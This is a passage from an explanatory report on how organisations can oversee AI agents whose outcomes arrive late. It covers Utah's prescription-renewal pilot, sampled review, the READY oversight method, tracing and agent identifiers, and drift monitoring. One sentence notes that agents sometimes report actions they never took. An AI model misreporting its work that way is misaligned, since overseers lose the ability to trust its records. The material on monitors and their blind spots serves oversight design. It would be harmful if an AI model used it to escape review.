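Suppose that all 250 patients in phase one finish without serious harm. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm to any one patient, and assume that one patient's result does not affect another's. The probability of a clean record over *n* patients is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became implausible, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

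*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm.

| Patients without serious harm | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But an agent that seriously harmed one patient in 500 would have an 8% chance of harming none of its first 1,250 patients. If it then renewed prescriptions for 100,000 people, it would seriously harm about 200. A single case of serious harm raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 patients.

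The evidence from Utah is weaker than the table suggests. In phase one, doctors can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient takes the drug, so a clean record shows that the agent and the doctors are safe together. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two would test the agent by itself, and a clean record there would give an upper bound of 0.3%. The risk ratings of doctors' disagreements with the agent give earlier evidence about the agent, but they miss any error that the doctors also missed.

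Harm may also go unreported. A patient who falls because her blood-pressure tablets are too strong may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. If only a share *s* of serious harms reaches the people keeping count, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). If one in five were reported to them, having no reports for 1,250 patients would show only that the rate was below 1.2%.

Harm to patients also takes time to appear. At 50 new patients a day, phase two would take 20 days, so it would end before anyone had finished a 30-day supply. Doctors would have reviewed all 1,000 decisions by then, but nobody would know how the treatments had turned out.

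Sampling in phase three can miss fairly common errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and 0.5% of them contain an error that a doctor would recognise. Reviewing 5% of the renewals gives a 22% chance of finding at least one error in a month, and reviewing 10% gives a 39% chance. Doctronic could improve its chances by reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners.

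None of this shows whether the agent is more dangerous than ordinary practice. Doctors make mistakes too, and patients who cannot get a renewal may go without their medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. But the state says on its status page that there is not yet robust evidence of benefits, because it plans to collect most of it in later phases. The strongest test would offer the agent to a random half of eligible patients and compare hospital admissions and missed doses in the two groups.

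### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's AI for cooling its data centres also went from giving advice to acting automatically. In 2016 the system recommended settings for pumps, fans and chillers, and operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction, and operators could take over at any time. Google and its research company DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months, as the system gathered more data.

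Faster feedback made this much easier than renewing prescriptions. Sensors record temperature and energy use continuously, so engineers can check the effect of every instruction rather than just a sample. If a room gets too warm, the ordinary controls can usually cool it before the heat damages the equipment. The sensors also measure something close to the outcome Google wants, whereas a doctor's agreement is only an indirect measure of a patient's health.

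A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it reaches 30,000 in about 104 days. These are weaker evidence than 30,000 patients, because decisions made minutes apart in the same building share the same weather and equipment, and all of them could fall within one mild spring. The 3/*n* rule assumes independent cases, so it would make the system look safer than the evidence supports. Engineers would still need to know what happens in a heatwave or when a pump fails, so they keep fixed limits and a fallback.

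### Choosing which cases people should review

Under Utah's plan, people review every case at first and then a random sample. If an agent's uncertain answers are more often wrong, they can catch more errors for the same amount of work by reviewing those answers first. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose such a policy and test it. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

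Their method, READY, starts with cases for which the right answers are on record. The agent works through them, and software scores the results. For each policy π in a set of possible rules for human oversight, READY estimates the reliability *R*(π) of the agent and people together, and the cost *C*(π). It then picks the cheapest policy that reaches a target *Y*:

choose π to minimise *C*(π), subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*.

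An organisation can add a limit on severe failures, since an average can hide a few disasters. READY then freezes the chosen policy and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it, because the policy that looks best on one set of cases was probably lucky on them. The policy fails if the new results do not give statistical support that it meets the target.

Two equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review. In an invented example, each is wrong in 27 of 100 cases. The first agent's 30 least confident answers include 20 of its 27 errors, so a person who reviewed and corrected those answers would raise accuracy to 93%. The second agent is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its 30 least confident answers include only about 8 errors, and the same review would raise its accuracy to only 81%.

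Chatrath and colleagues tested READY on a medical audit with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. In one task, the agent searches an intensive-care patient's records to decide whether her kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes or no, or gives one of two reasons why it can't tell, and reports its confidence. The policy decides which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

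| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases a person must review to qualify at 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The agents are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would need about 96 more reviews over 1,000 audits. The 76% target may seem low for so much review, since reviewing a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers would raise accuracy to about 83% if clinicians corrected every error they saw. Part of the gap is presumably a margin for statistical uncertainty, because a policy must score above 76% on the test cases to show that it can reliably reach 76%. The agents' stated confidence may also have been a poor guide to their errors.

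Even so, a system that qualifies at 76% could get nearly a quarter of audits wrong. That might be acceptable for a first look at old records, but hardly for deciding who sees a cancer specialist. READY shows the shortfall before anyone relies on the agent, whereas Utah's agreement does not, because it sets no pass mark.

When people step in only at the end, READY can test many policies without running the agent again, because it can replay the saved answers under each policy. If a person can interrupt the agent halfway, this changes what happens next, so the agent has to run again or in a simulation. READY also needs cases with known answers that resemble future cases. The invented hospital would wait 90 days for those answers, and would need about 30,000 of them to show with READY that its serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

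### When to move on and when to go back

Suppose the hospital lets its agent leave the approval stage after 1,000 referrals with few serious errors. At 400 a day, the agent would reach 1,000 on the third day, long before the first 90-day outcome, so the hospital should count only referrals whose outcomes are known. It could also start with 40 referrals a day. The agent would then take 25 days to sort 1,000, and the last of their outcomes would arrive about 115 days after the start. However, at most 3,600 decisions would be unverified at any time, compared with 36,000 at full volume.

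Evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its refusals too cautious. Those refusals made up about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 31%). Doctors agreed with the agent's refusal of another 19%, but a more lenient version might approve some of those too. The 91% agreement rate cannot be used to predict how many. Doctors should review the new version's renewals before they reach the pharmacy, at least until they have seen enough of those the old version would have refused.

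Each new group of drugs also needs its own first phase, however many patients have already used the system. Pavelle hopes to add injections, including diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe, but a good record with tablets would be weak evidence that the agent asks the right questions about injections.

An organisation also needs a rule for reducing an agent's authority. Utah can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement does not specify which results would return the agent from phase two to phase one. Richardson's traffic agents, by contrast, had a fixed rule for handing control back to the city's ordinary controller. A hospital would find this harder because its fallback is the triage nurses. If it moves them to other jobs as soon as sampled review begins, it can't hand 320 routine placements a day back to them when something goes wrong. It should keep enough of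 them available at least until the outcomes from the latest stage are known.

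## What must be recorded when a case passes between organisations?

Before the hospital can judge its agent by outcomes, somebody has to match each outcome to the agent's earlier decision. On day 90 the specialist enters the woman's tumour in the clinic's records under her patient number. The agent's decision is in a software log under a request number that the clinic's system does not hold. A developer who wants to know what the agent read on day 0 needs something that connects the two entries.

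### How a software trace works

Engineers solved a smaller version of this problem for websites. One click on a "buy" button may set off a dozen programs, and when the page fails to load, somebody has to find out which one caused the failure. Each program records a span, which gives the name of an operation, when it started and ended, and whether it failed. All the spans from one click share a trace ID. Each span also holds the ID of its parent, the span of the operation that called it.

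The programs pass these identifiers along with the request. *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from W3C, which sets many of the web's technical rules, defines a short line of text that carries them. The line consists of a version number, a 32-character trace ID, a 16-character parent ID, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the request. A program that receives the line keeps the trace ID, replaces the parent ID with its own span's ID, and sends the updated line with any request it makes.

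Suppose the family doctor's software sends the woman's letter to the hospital electronically. With shortened identifiers, the spans might look like this.

| Program | Trace ID | Span ID | Parent ID | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's referral software | 7f3a | 01 | none | 6.0 seconds |
| Hospital's intake system | 7f3a | 02 | 01 | 5.8 seconds |
| Agent | 7f3a | 03 | 02 | 5.5 seconds |
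| Booking software | 7f3a | 04 | 03 | 0.3 seconds |

The parent IDs give the order of the calls, and subtraction shows where the time went. The agent waited 0.3 seconds for the booking software, so it spent the other 5.2 seconds on its own work.

The line of text carries only identifiers. Each organisation keeps its own spans, so nobody could see all four rows unless the doctor's supplier and the hospital pooled their records. The hospital might also break the link. W3C lets a service start a new trace when a request crosses its boundary, so that outsiders cannot connect one request with another, but it asks suppliers to do this as little as possible. If the intake system started a new trace, the hospital's three spans would have a different trace ID, and nothing in them would point back to the doctor.

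### What an agent's trace should contain

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the fields in a trace, such as the agent's identifier and version, the model it used, the conversation, and how much text the model read and wrote. Software records the agent's instructions and the messages it received only if somebody switches that on. A default trace could therefore show that the hospital's agent read 600 words without showing the letter.

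The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of record, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the AI provider. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project had made no official release there by 21 August. Two organisations that adopt the conventions a few months apart may record the same thing under different names.

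Even a full set of these fields would leave out some of what an investigator needs.

| What to record | In the woman's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The sorting rules and agent version in use on day 0 | Whether the rules were at fault |
| Data seen | The letter, with no blood result attached | Whether the agent could have known |
| Tool call | A request to put her in the routine queue | What the agent tried to do |
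| Authority | The department that allowed the agent to book, and any limits it set | Who could have restricted it |
| Approval | None, or the name of the nurse who approved and the time | Whether a person looked at the case |
| System response | "Accepted", with a booking number | Whether the action took effect |

Ordinary logs are most likely to miss the authority under which an agent acted. Suppose the hospital's cancer and heart departments both let the same agent use the booking software, under different rules. The log records every booking under the agent's account, so nobody can tell which department's rules applied. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that investigators cannot reliably reconstruct this afterwards from standard audit logs and traces. It proposes attaching a lasting identifier to each grant of authority and copying it onto every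 action taken under that grant, including actions by any agents that the original agent starts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would carry similar information inside existing traces, which seems more practical than asking four organisations to replace their tracing software.

Approvals also go unrecorded. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but omit who asked for an action and who approved it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends arranging all these records as a decision path, which links an action to the prompts, documents, rules and delegations that led to it.

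Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, would also keep the agent's written reasoning, because many failures are visible only in the sequence of steps. The reasoning can show a developer where to look, but it is weaker evidence of what happened than the booking software's response, because agents sometimes report actions they never took.

None of these records contains the real outcome of the case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record with 12 fields, including "outcome", which can be "completed", "failed" or "rejected". That log would have marked the woman's referral as "completed". Someone else has to supply the real outcome later, in a separate record.

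### Where the woman's referral loses its identifier

| Day | Who makes the record | What it contains | Identifier | Connection to the agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Family doctor | Referral letter | Trace ID 7f3a | Yes, if the hospital keeps the trace ID |
| 0 | Family doctor | Order for a blood test | Laboratory order number | None |
| 0 | Hospital's agent | Choice of the routine queue | Trace ID 7f3a and a booking number | This is the decision |
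| 2 | Laboratory | Severe anaemia | Laboratory order number | None |
| 90 | Hospital's specialist | Tumour | Hospital patient number | Only through the booking number |
| 120 | Funder | Bill for the appointment | Claim number | None |

The trace ends about six seconds after it begins, when the doctor's software receives confirmation. The blood test is not part of it, because the doctor's software sent the order to the laboratory as a separate request. The appointment on day 90 and the bill each start a new trace. Tracing could therefore work perfectly in all four organisations without connecting the diagnosis to the decision.

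The case needs an identifier that lasts as long as the case does. The doctor's software could create a referral number and put it on both the letter and the blood order. The hospital would store it with the agent's trace ID, then copy it to the appointment, the specialist's report and the bill. On day 90 a developer could go from the diagnosis to the appointment, then use the referral number to find the letter and instructions that the agent had read. The hospital could also have used the number to match the laboratory's result to the patient's referral on day 2.

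A diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the agent was wrong, since some tumours give no sign in a referral letter. The specialist's report therefore needs a field for the queue the patient should have joined, given what the doctor knew on day 0. It should also give the dates when the specialist saw the patient and when the team running the agent received the report. The gap between these dates is *r* in the earlier formula for feedback delay, and the hospital cannot reduce *r* without measuring it.

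Links fail because people forget to copy numbers. If staff copy the referral number correctly 95% of the time at each of three steps, the hospital can trace 0.95³, or about 86%, of diagnoses back to a decision. The untraced cases may also be the most serious. Suppose two of each day's eight misplaced patients became so ill that they went to an emergency department, where nobody asked for a referral number. The hospital would count six errors a day instead of eight, and its measured error rate would be 1.5% instead of 2%. It could find some of the missing cases by searching for serious diagnoses among everyone referred in the past year, but if a patient had two referrals, the diagnosis might be linked to the wrong one.

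### Identifying the agent

A referral number identifies the case, but investigators also need to know which agent acted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents built from the same release share the same model fingerprint, so the model's name isn't enough to tell them apart. The access tokens that let software into a service aren't enough either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that a token works for a single service, so it cannot link an agent's actions across services or link an agent to the helpers it creates.

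*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. Part of the identifier would be the same for every instance of the system, and the rest would be unique to that instance. It would come with other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. If the hospital's agent started a helper to telephone patients, for example, an investigator could trace a complaint about a call back to the agent.

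The company that runs the AI system for its users would issue the identifier, and services such as the booking software would check it. A digital signature would show who issued the identifier, but the service must also check that it belongs to the instance in use, because an impostor could copy a genuine one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require identifiers for large financial transactions, and that services could limit the rate of requests from agents without one.

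*Who is the 'I' in AI?* instead favours decentralised identifiers, which software generates with cryptography, without a central issuer, so that no two are the same. But a unique identifier doesn't show who is responsible for an agent, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, possibly through an intermediary that reveals the name only when an investigator needs it.

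There are several serious objections:

- Privacy. Anyone who collects identifiers could follow an agent from service to service, much as advertisers follow people with cookies, and learn a lot about its user.
- Evasion. A user can copy an agent's inputs into a new conversation, which breaks the link to the old one. People who run a model on their own computers may have no company to issue an identifier, and a user with a valid one could lend it.
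- False blame. An attacker who copied an identifier could make somebody else's agent look guilty. Chan and colleagues say that investigators should not treat identifiers as conclusive evidence.
- Unreliable certificates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recalls TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the others.
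- Cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as unresolved, and considers it too early to tell whether such schemes will work at scale.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mostly where agents handle money or contact people. The objections about evasion are strongest on the open internet, where services have little information about the agents that use them. They matter much less in the invented hospital, which chose its agent and can refuse requests from any other. There, an agent identifier is mainly an easy way to record which version made each decision.

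### Rebuilding a process from its records

Once records share an identifier, analysts can use process mining to work out how a process really runs. Process mining starts from an event log, in which each row has at least a case, an activity and a time, according to *Process mining applications in healthcare*. Software sorts each case's events by time, counts how often one activity directly follows another, and draws a map with an arrow for each common pair.

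*A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (Calegari, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample log in which a patient, a gynaecologist and a laboratory all use the same case number. This is part of the log.

| Time | Participant | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 07:17:21 | Gynaecologist | Sends a blood sample |
| 07:17:25 | Laboratory | Receives the sample |
| 07:17:25 | Laboratory | Analyses it |
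| 07:17:27 | Laboratory | Sends the results |
| 07:17:30 | Gynaecologist | Receives them |
| 07:17:33 | Gynaecologist | Sends a prescription |

The whole case, from the patient's first message to the prescription's arrival, takes 31 seconds, so the times cannot come from a real clinic. The format is still useful because it gives every message between participants one row for sending and another for receiving. If a letter still has no receiving row a day after it was sent, it has probably been lost, and somebody can look for it.

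A map made from the invented hospital's log alone would show an orderly process in which a letter arrives, the agent chooses a queue and the patient is seen. Adding the laboratory's events would show that worrying blood results arrived after the agent's choice and were not followed by a change of queue. Combining logs takes work even inside one building. *Analyzing Healthcare Processes with Incremental Process Discovery*, a study of lung cancer care, had to gather its events from a hospital's medical records and a separate radiology system.

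### Events that belong to several cases

In a traditional log, each event belongs to exactly one case. Suppose the woman's doctor had also referred her to a heart clinic, and both clinics needed the same blood test. If each referral is a case, the analyst has to copy the test into both, so the log shows two tests instead of one. If the patient is the case, events from the two referrals mix, and someone reading the map may conclude that a heart scan leads to a cancer appointment.

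An object-centric log avoids this by letting an event refer to any number of things, or objects. In this example, R1 is the original referral, R2 is the referral to the heart clinic and B1 is the blood test.

| Day | Event | Patient | Referral | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doctor orders a blood test | P1 | R1, R2 | B1 |
| 0 | Agent chooses the routine queue | P1 | R1 | |
| 2 | Laboratory reports severe anaemia | P1 | R1, R2 | B1 |
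| 5 | Heart clinic does a scan | P1 | R2 | |
| 90 | Specialist finds a tumour | P1 | R1 | |

An analyst who follows R1 sees the blood result two days after the agent's choice but doesn't see the heart scan in between. One who follows B1 counts one test. The OCEL 2.0 format supports logs like this, but *Time and Relations into Focus* (2025) reports that no standard model for such data was yet widely accepted.

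*On the Creation of Object-Centric Event Logs from Patient Journeys* (Bala, Borak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build object-centric logs from what patients report. It uses patients' reports because no central system records a patient's whole journey, so the patient often knows more about it than any one organisation does. Its example is a fictional teacher with a rare muscle disease. An ear, nose and throat doctor blames tension, an emergency department sends her home, and a neurology clinic blames her thyroid. A private specialist makes the diagnosis nearly two years after she first mentioned her symptoms. In a case like this, the earlier doctors' records would still contain their original conclusions.

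The researchers used 280 synthetic patients with the same disease because privacy rules kept them from publishing real patients' data. These patients reported 13,684 facts, such as visits, tests and treatments. Of these, 6,338 (46%) produced no event in the log, mostly because they concerned things that had not happened or were only planned. The 6,338 include 956 facts with no usable date.

In a slow process, a missed appointment may be the only sign of trouble, so things that did not happen matter too. Bala and colleagues recorded them in the log as objects without events, but the standard analysis software they used ignores such objects. An analyst looking for missed appointments would have to search the log directly.

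Vague dates also made the order of events unreliable. When a patient remembered only the month of an event, its date in the log was the first day of that month. As a result, 31% of neighbouring events for the same patient had identical times, and the software ordered them arbitrarily. That could reverse cause and effect, for example by placing a side effect before the drug that caused it.

Following several objects let the researchers count changes of treatment more precisely. With the patient as the case, they found 114 times when one treatment started directly after another ended, but some of these could have been treatments for different illnesses. When they followed each illness separately, they found 80, all of which were switches to a different treatment for the same illness. Bala and colleagues also kept a second log of when each fact was reported or corrected, which the hospital needs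 to measure *r*. The study shows that the format can hold this information. It doesn't show how accurately real patients would supply it, because the patients were synthetic and nobody checked the facts against an independent source.

### Record systems that already cross organisations

Governments and insurers already hold records that cover many organisations. *Healthcare trajectories of aging individuals during their last year of life* turned administrative health databases into a single event log that followed people across services, organisations and regions for a year. The researchers used only the service and date of each event, although they note that such logs can also include costs and resources.

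A log like that could show the woman's visit to her doctor, her appointment on day 90 and her later surgery, making the long gap clear. The study's subject also implies that its data included deaths, which are a real outcome. But a log of only services and dates would omit the referral letter, the blood result, the queue and the agent's version. A researcher could find that patients at one hospital waited longer and died more often, but not which decisions were wrong. Administrative records also tend to be more useful for studying a process afterwards than for helping a patient on day 2.

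Utah's renewal agent consults Surescripts, a prescription network, while handling a case, but a prescription record does not show whether the patient took the drug or whether it worked.

### Obstacles to sharing records

A trace that includes the referral letter is a medical record and needs to be protected as one. W3C forbids personal information in the identifiers that programs pass along, so the referral number should be random, not built from a name or date of birth. The hospital can keep the letter in its medical records and store only a pointer to it in the trace. The laboratory and the funder would then see the number but not the letter. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that any shared format should specify from the start what organisations log, who may read it and how long they keep it. Deleting everything after 30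 days would protect privacy, but the hospital would have nothing to compare with a diagnosis on day 90.

A manufacturer that shared its full production records with a parts supplier would reveal how much it makes and where its machines fail. It could instead report only the serial numbers of failed parts and the dates they failed. The supplier could then work out a failure rate, because it already knows how many parts it sold. Some manufacturers may still refuse, since a list of failures could embarrass them in a dispute over a recall.

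Storage is a smaller problem for this hospital than for a large online service. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank that logged every step its agents took would face impractical costs. Huo and colleagues say that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). That is about 0.4 megabytes of text. At that size, full traces for all 36,000 unverified decisions would take about 14 gigabytes. If the software saved the whole conversation again at each of 40 steps, the total would be about 20 times larger, which would still fit on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting and searching the records would probably cost more than storing them.

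Busy services often save money by keeping only a sample of traces, such as 1 in 100. This works for a website, where the same fault will soon happen again. At the hospital it would discard the traces of 99% of misplaced patients long before anyone knew of the mistake. If four organisations each sampled independently at that rate, the chance that all of them kept the same case would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The flag in W3C's line of text lets the first organisation signal its choice to the rest, but it is only a recommendation, partly because an attacker could set it on every request and run up the bill. A slow process needs to keep at least a short record of every decision until that decision's outcome is known.

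Incompatible formats are the most tedious obstacle. AI 800-4, a report by the US standards agency NIST, also identifies fragmented logging as a problem. The doctor, the laboratory, the hospital and the funder bought their software from different companies at different times, and none can make the others replace it. They could start by agreeing on five fields: the referral number, the event, the date it happened, the date somebody reported it, and the organisation responsible. The agent's full trace can stay at the hospital in whatever format its supplier uses, as long as it includes the referral number.

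## How can an agent be monitored while its outcomes are unknown?

A referral number on every record lets the hospital trace a diagnosis back to the agent's decision, but only after the diagnosis has been made. If the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, the first late diagnoses that could confirm the change would arrive three months later. By then, the agent would have sent 720 more patients than usual to the wrong queue. The hospital needs earlier signs of a problem, and some idea of how reliable those signs are.

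### What people who monitor AI find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) collects the problems that practitioners report and divides monitoring into six categories. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops from April and May 2025. The report lists 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a wider consortium as attending the workshops, which adds up to 216, but it also gives a total of more than 250.

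| Category | What it asks | An example at the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do patients join the right queue? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Can the agent always reach the booking software? |
| Human factors | Can people understand it, and is its work good? | Do clerks notice when its choice looks odd? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Could someone word a letter to jump the queue? |
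| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does it open only the records it is allowed to? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people more widely? | Do some groups now wait longer than others? |

Missing outcomes hinder monitoring most in the functionality category. Workshop participants complained that they lacked good sets of cases with known right answers, and that some kinds of performance show up only after long tracking, which takes extra logging and patience. The fragmented logging described earlier belongs to the operations category. With many agents, communication delays also make it impossible to record all their states at the same moment.

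Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A hospital can measure its agent's response time to the millisecond, so its dashboard may include detailed data on speed but none on tumours.

Rao and colleagues catalogue opinions and published work but don't test any monitoring method. Their literature search ended in June 2025. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but it doesn't show a hospital which methods work.

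### How soon each method gives a signal

| Method | First signal at the hospital | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action and rule checks | Seconds for one case, days for a trend | Wrong decisions that break no rule |
| Input drift | A day to a week | A change in what the same letter means for the patient |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | A day to a week | Errors the agent is sure about |
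| Proxy outcomes | Two days to several weeks | Harm that the proxy doesn't reflect |
| Expert audit | One week to several months | Errors that an expert cannot see in the records |
| Late outcomes | 90 days | Patients whose results never come back |

### Checking what the agent does

A rule check tests whether an action meets a set condition. The hospital's software could refuse any booking without a valid patient number, and hold any letter that mentions a lump if the agent has chosen the routine queue. Both checks work before the outcome is known. But a wrong decision often looks like an ordinary one, so the letter about the woman with the tumour could have passed both.

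Counting the agent's actions can reveal a problem that no single action shows. The agent marks an average of 80 of its 400 daily referrals as urgent. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. If the agent began to misplace 16 patients a day instead of eight, the average would fall by one standard deviation, to 72.

On a Shewhart control chart, the oldest kind, staff investigate any day more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means fewer than 56 urgent patients. They would wait about 50 days, on average, for a day that low. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

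*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 80 − *x*ₜ − 4).

Here *x*ₜ is the day's number of urgent patients, and the 4 allows for ordinary variation. Staff investigate when *S* reaches 40. At 72 urgent patients a day, *S* grows by about 4 a day, so it reaches 40 in about ten days. With no real change, there would be less than one false alarm a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends Shewhart charts for sudden shifts and CUSUM charts for small, persistent ones.

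Ten days is much better than 90, but the alarm is ambiguous because the number of patients marked urgent also falls when fewer people are seriously ill. The chart would also stay flat if the agent wrongly marked eight other patients as urgent at the same time, because the two kinds of error would cancel out.

### Checking what the agent receives

Input drift is a change in the incoming cases. Banks often measure it with the population stability index (PSI). They divide cases into categories and compare each category's share now, *aᵢ*, with its share in an earlier reference period, *eᵢ*:

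PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*).

Suppose 30% of last year's referral letters were short, 50% were medium and 20% were long. This month the shares are 55%, 35% and 10%. Then

PSI = 0.25 ln(0.55/0.30) − 0.15 ln(0.35/0.50) − 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.27.

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that this threshold has little theory behind it and no known error rate. It can mislead when there are few cases. With ten categories and only 40 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.2.

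Dolin and colleagues describe a permutation test that gives a better threshold. The hospital pools the old and new letters, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the PSI between the groups. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the real PSI is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even a real shift may be harmless. If doctors' letters get shorter, the doctors may be leaving out symptoms, or they may be using a new form that puts the same facts in fewer words. Somebody has to read a few letters to find out which.

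The PSI can't detect concept drift, the more dangerous failure, in which how cases relate to outcomes changes while the cases look the same. Suppose family doctors begin to treat mild anaemia themselves and refer tired patients only if treatment fails. The agent might receive much the same mix of letters as before, but a letter about tiredness would now more often concern someone seriously ill.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

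Some systems attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, their average is an estimate of accuracy. For example, if the agent makes 300 decisions with 99% confidence and 100 with 95%, the expected number of errors is

300 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.05 = 8.

This estimate needs no diagnoses, and it would be accurate for the invented hospital as long as the agent stayed calibrated. But if tired patients became sicker, the agent could keep placing them in the routine queue with 99% confidence, and the estimate would stay at eight errors even if the real number had risen to 16. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically overstate a model's performance when its managers most need an accurate figure.

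Comparing the agent with a different model can help. If they used to disagree about 5% of letters and now disagree about 10%, something has probably changed. But if both were trained on the same old records, they may make the same mistakes about the tired patients, which the comparison would not reveal.

### Two tests with a hidden change

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested whether monitors that need no outcomes would notice concept drift. They trained a model on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. Then they built a simulator of the survey and gradually weakened one link in it. The simulated workers still said that their mental health interfered with their work, but this became a poorer sign that they had sought treatment, as might happen if more of them turned to self-help.

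The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, so more than 30% of the people it picked out had not sought treatment. Neither a statistical test on the three most influential survey answers nor a check on how all the answers fitted together raised an alarm.

Another monitor tracked the largest change in any of the 22 answers and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to sampling noise. This is the likely explanation because the simulator was designed to leave the distribution of answers unchanged, although alarms were somewhat more common late in the simulation (9 of the last 11 steps, compared with 5 of the first 10). A team could not have used these alarms to tell when the model really began to fail.

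The researchers also tried a detector that used true outcomes and raised an alarm when precision had fallen by more than 5 percentage points. They assumed 300 new cases a day.

| Delay before outcomes arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | About day 10 |
| One week | About day 17 |
| One month | None within the simulation |
| One year | None within the simulation |

The simulation lasted only about 35 days, so the detector with a one-month delay could not detect the decline before the run ended. On the same schedule, it would have raised its first alarm around day 40, a month late.

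The simulator may be more useful before deployment. Precision fell below 0.70 once the link had weakened by about 35%, with a plausible range of 21% to 44% across repeated runs. None of the links for the next four most influential answers caused a similar failure, even at half strength. A company that trusted the simulator would therefore know which link to check most often. However, the simulator assumes fairly simple relationships between answers, and these results come from one survey.

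Solozobov tested a wider monitoring framework on 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The framework has seven kinds of signal, but the experiment used only three: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, and its uncertainty. The model learned from the first 30 days of data. Solozobov then altered the data in each of the next five 30-day periods.

When the inputs changed, the monitors detected it in all five periods, whether or not the fraud labels also changed. They detected nothing in any period when only the labels changed, even though the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2% by the last one. They could not have detected this change because they were not given the labels.

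The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. A change counted as detected if the combined score differed by more than 0.05 from its value on the same data without the change. A real bank has no unaltered copy of this month's payments to compare with. The model was very weak too, with an F1 score of 0.133 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of frauds a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.)

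One part of the framework would be easy for a hospital to copy. It includes a freshness score that falls as the latest confirmed outcomes get older:

*F*(*t*) = e^(−0.02*t*),

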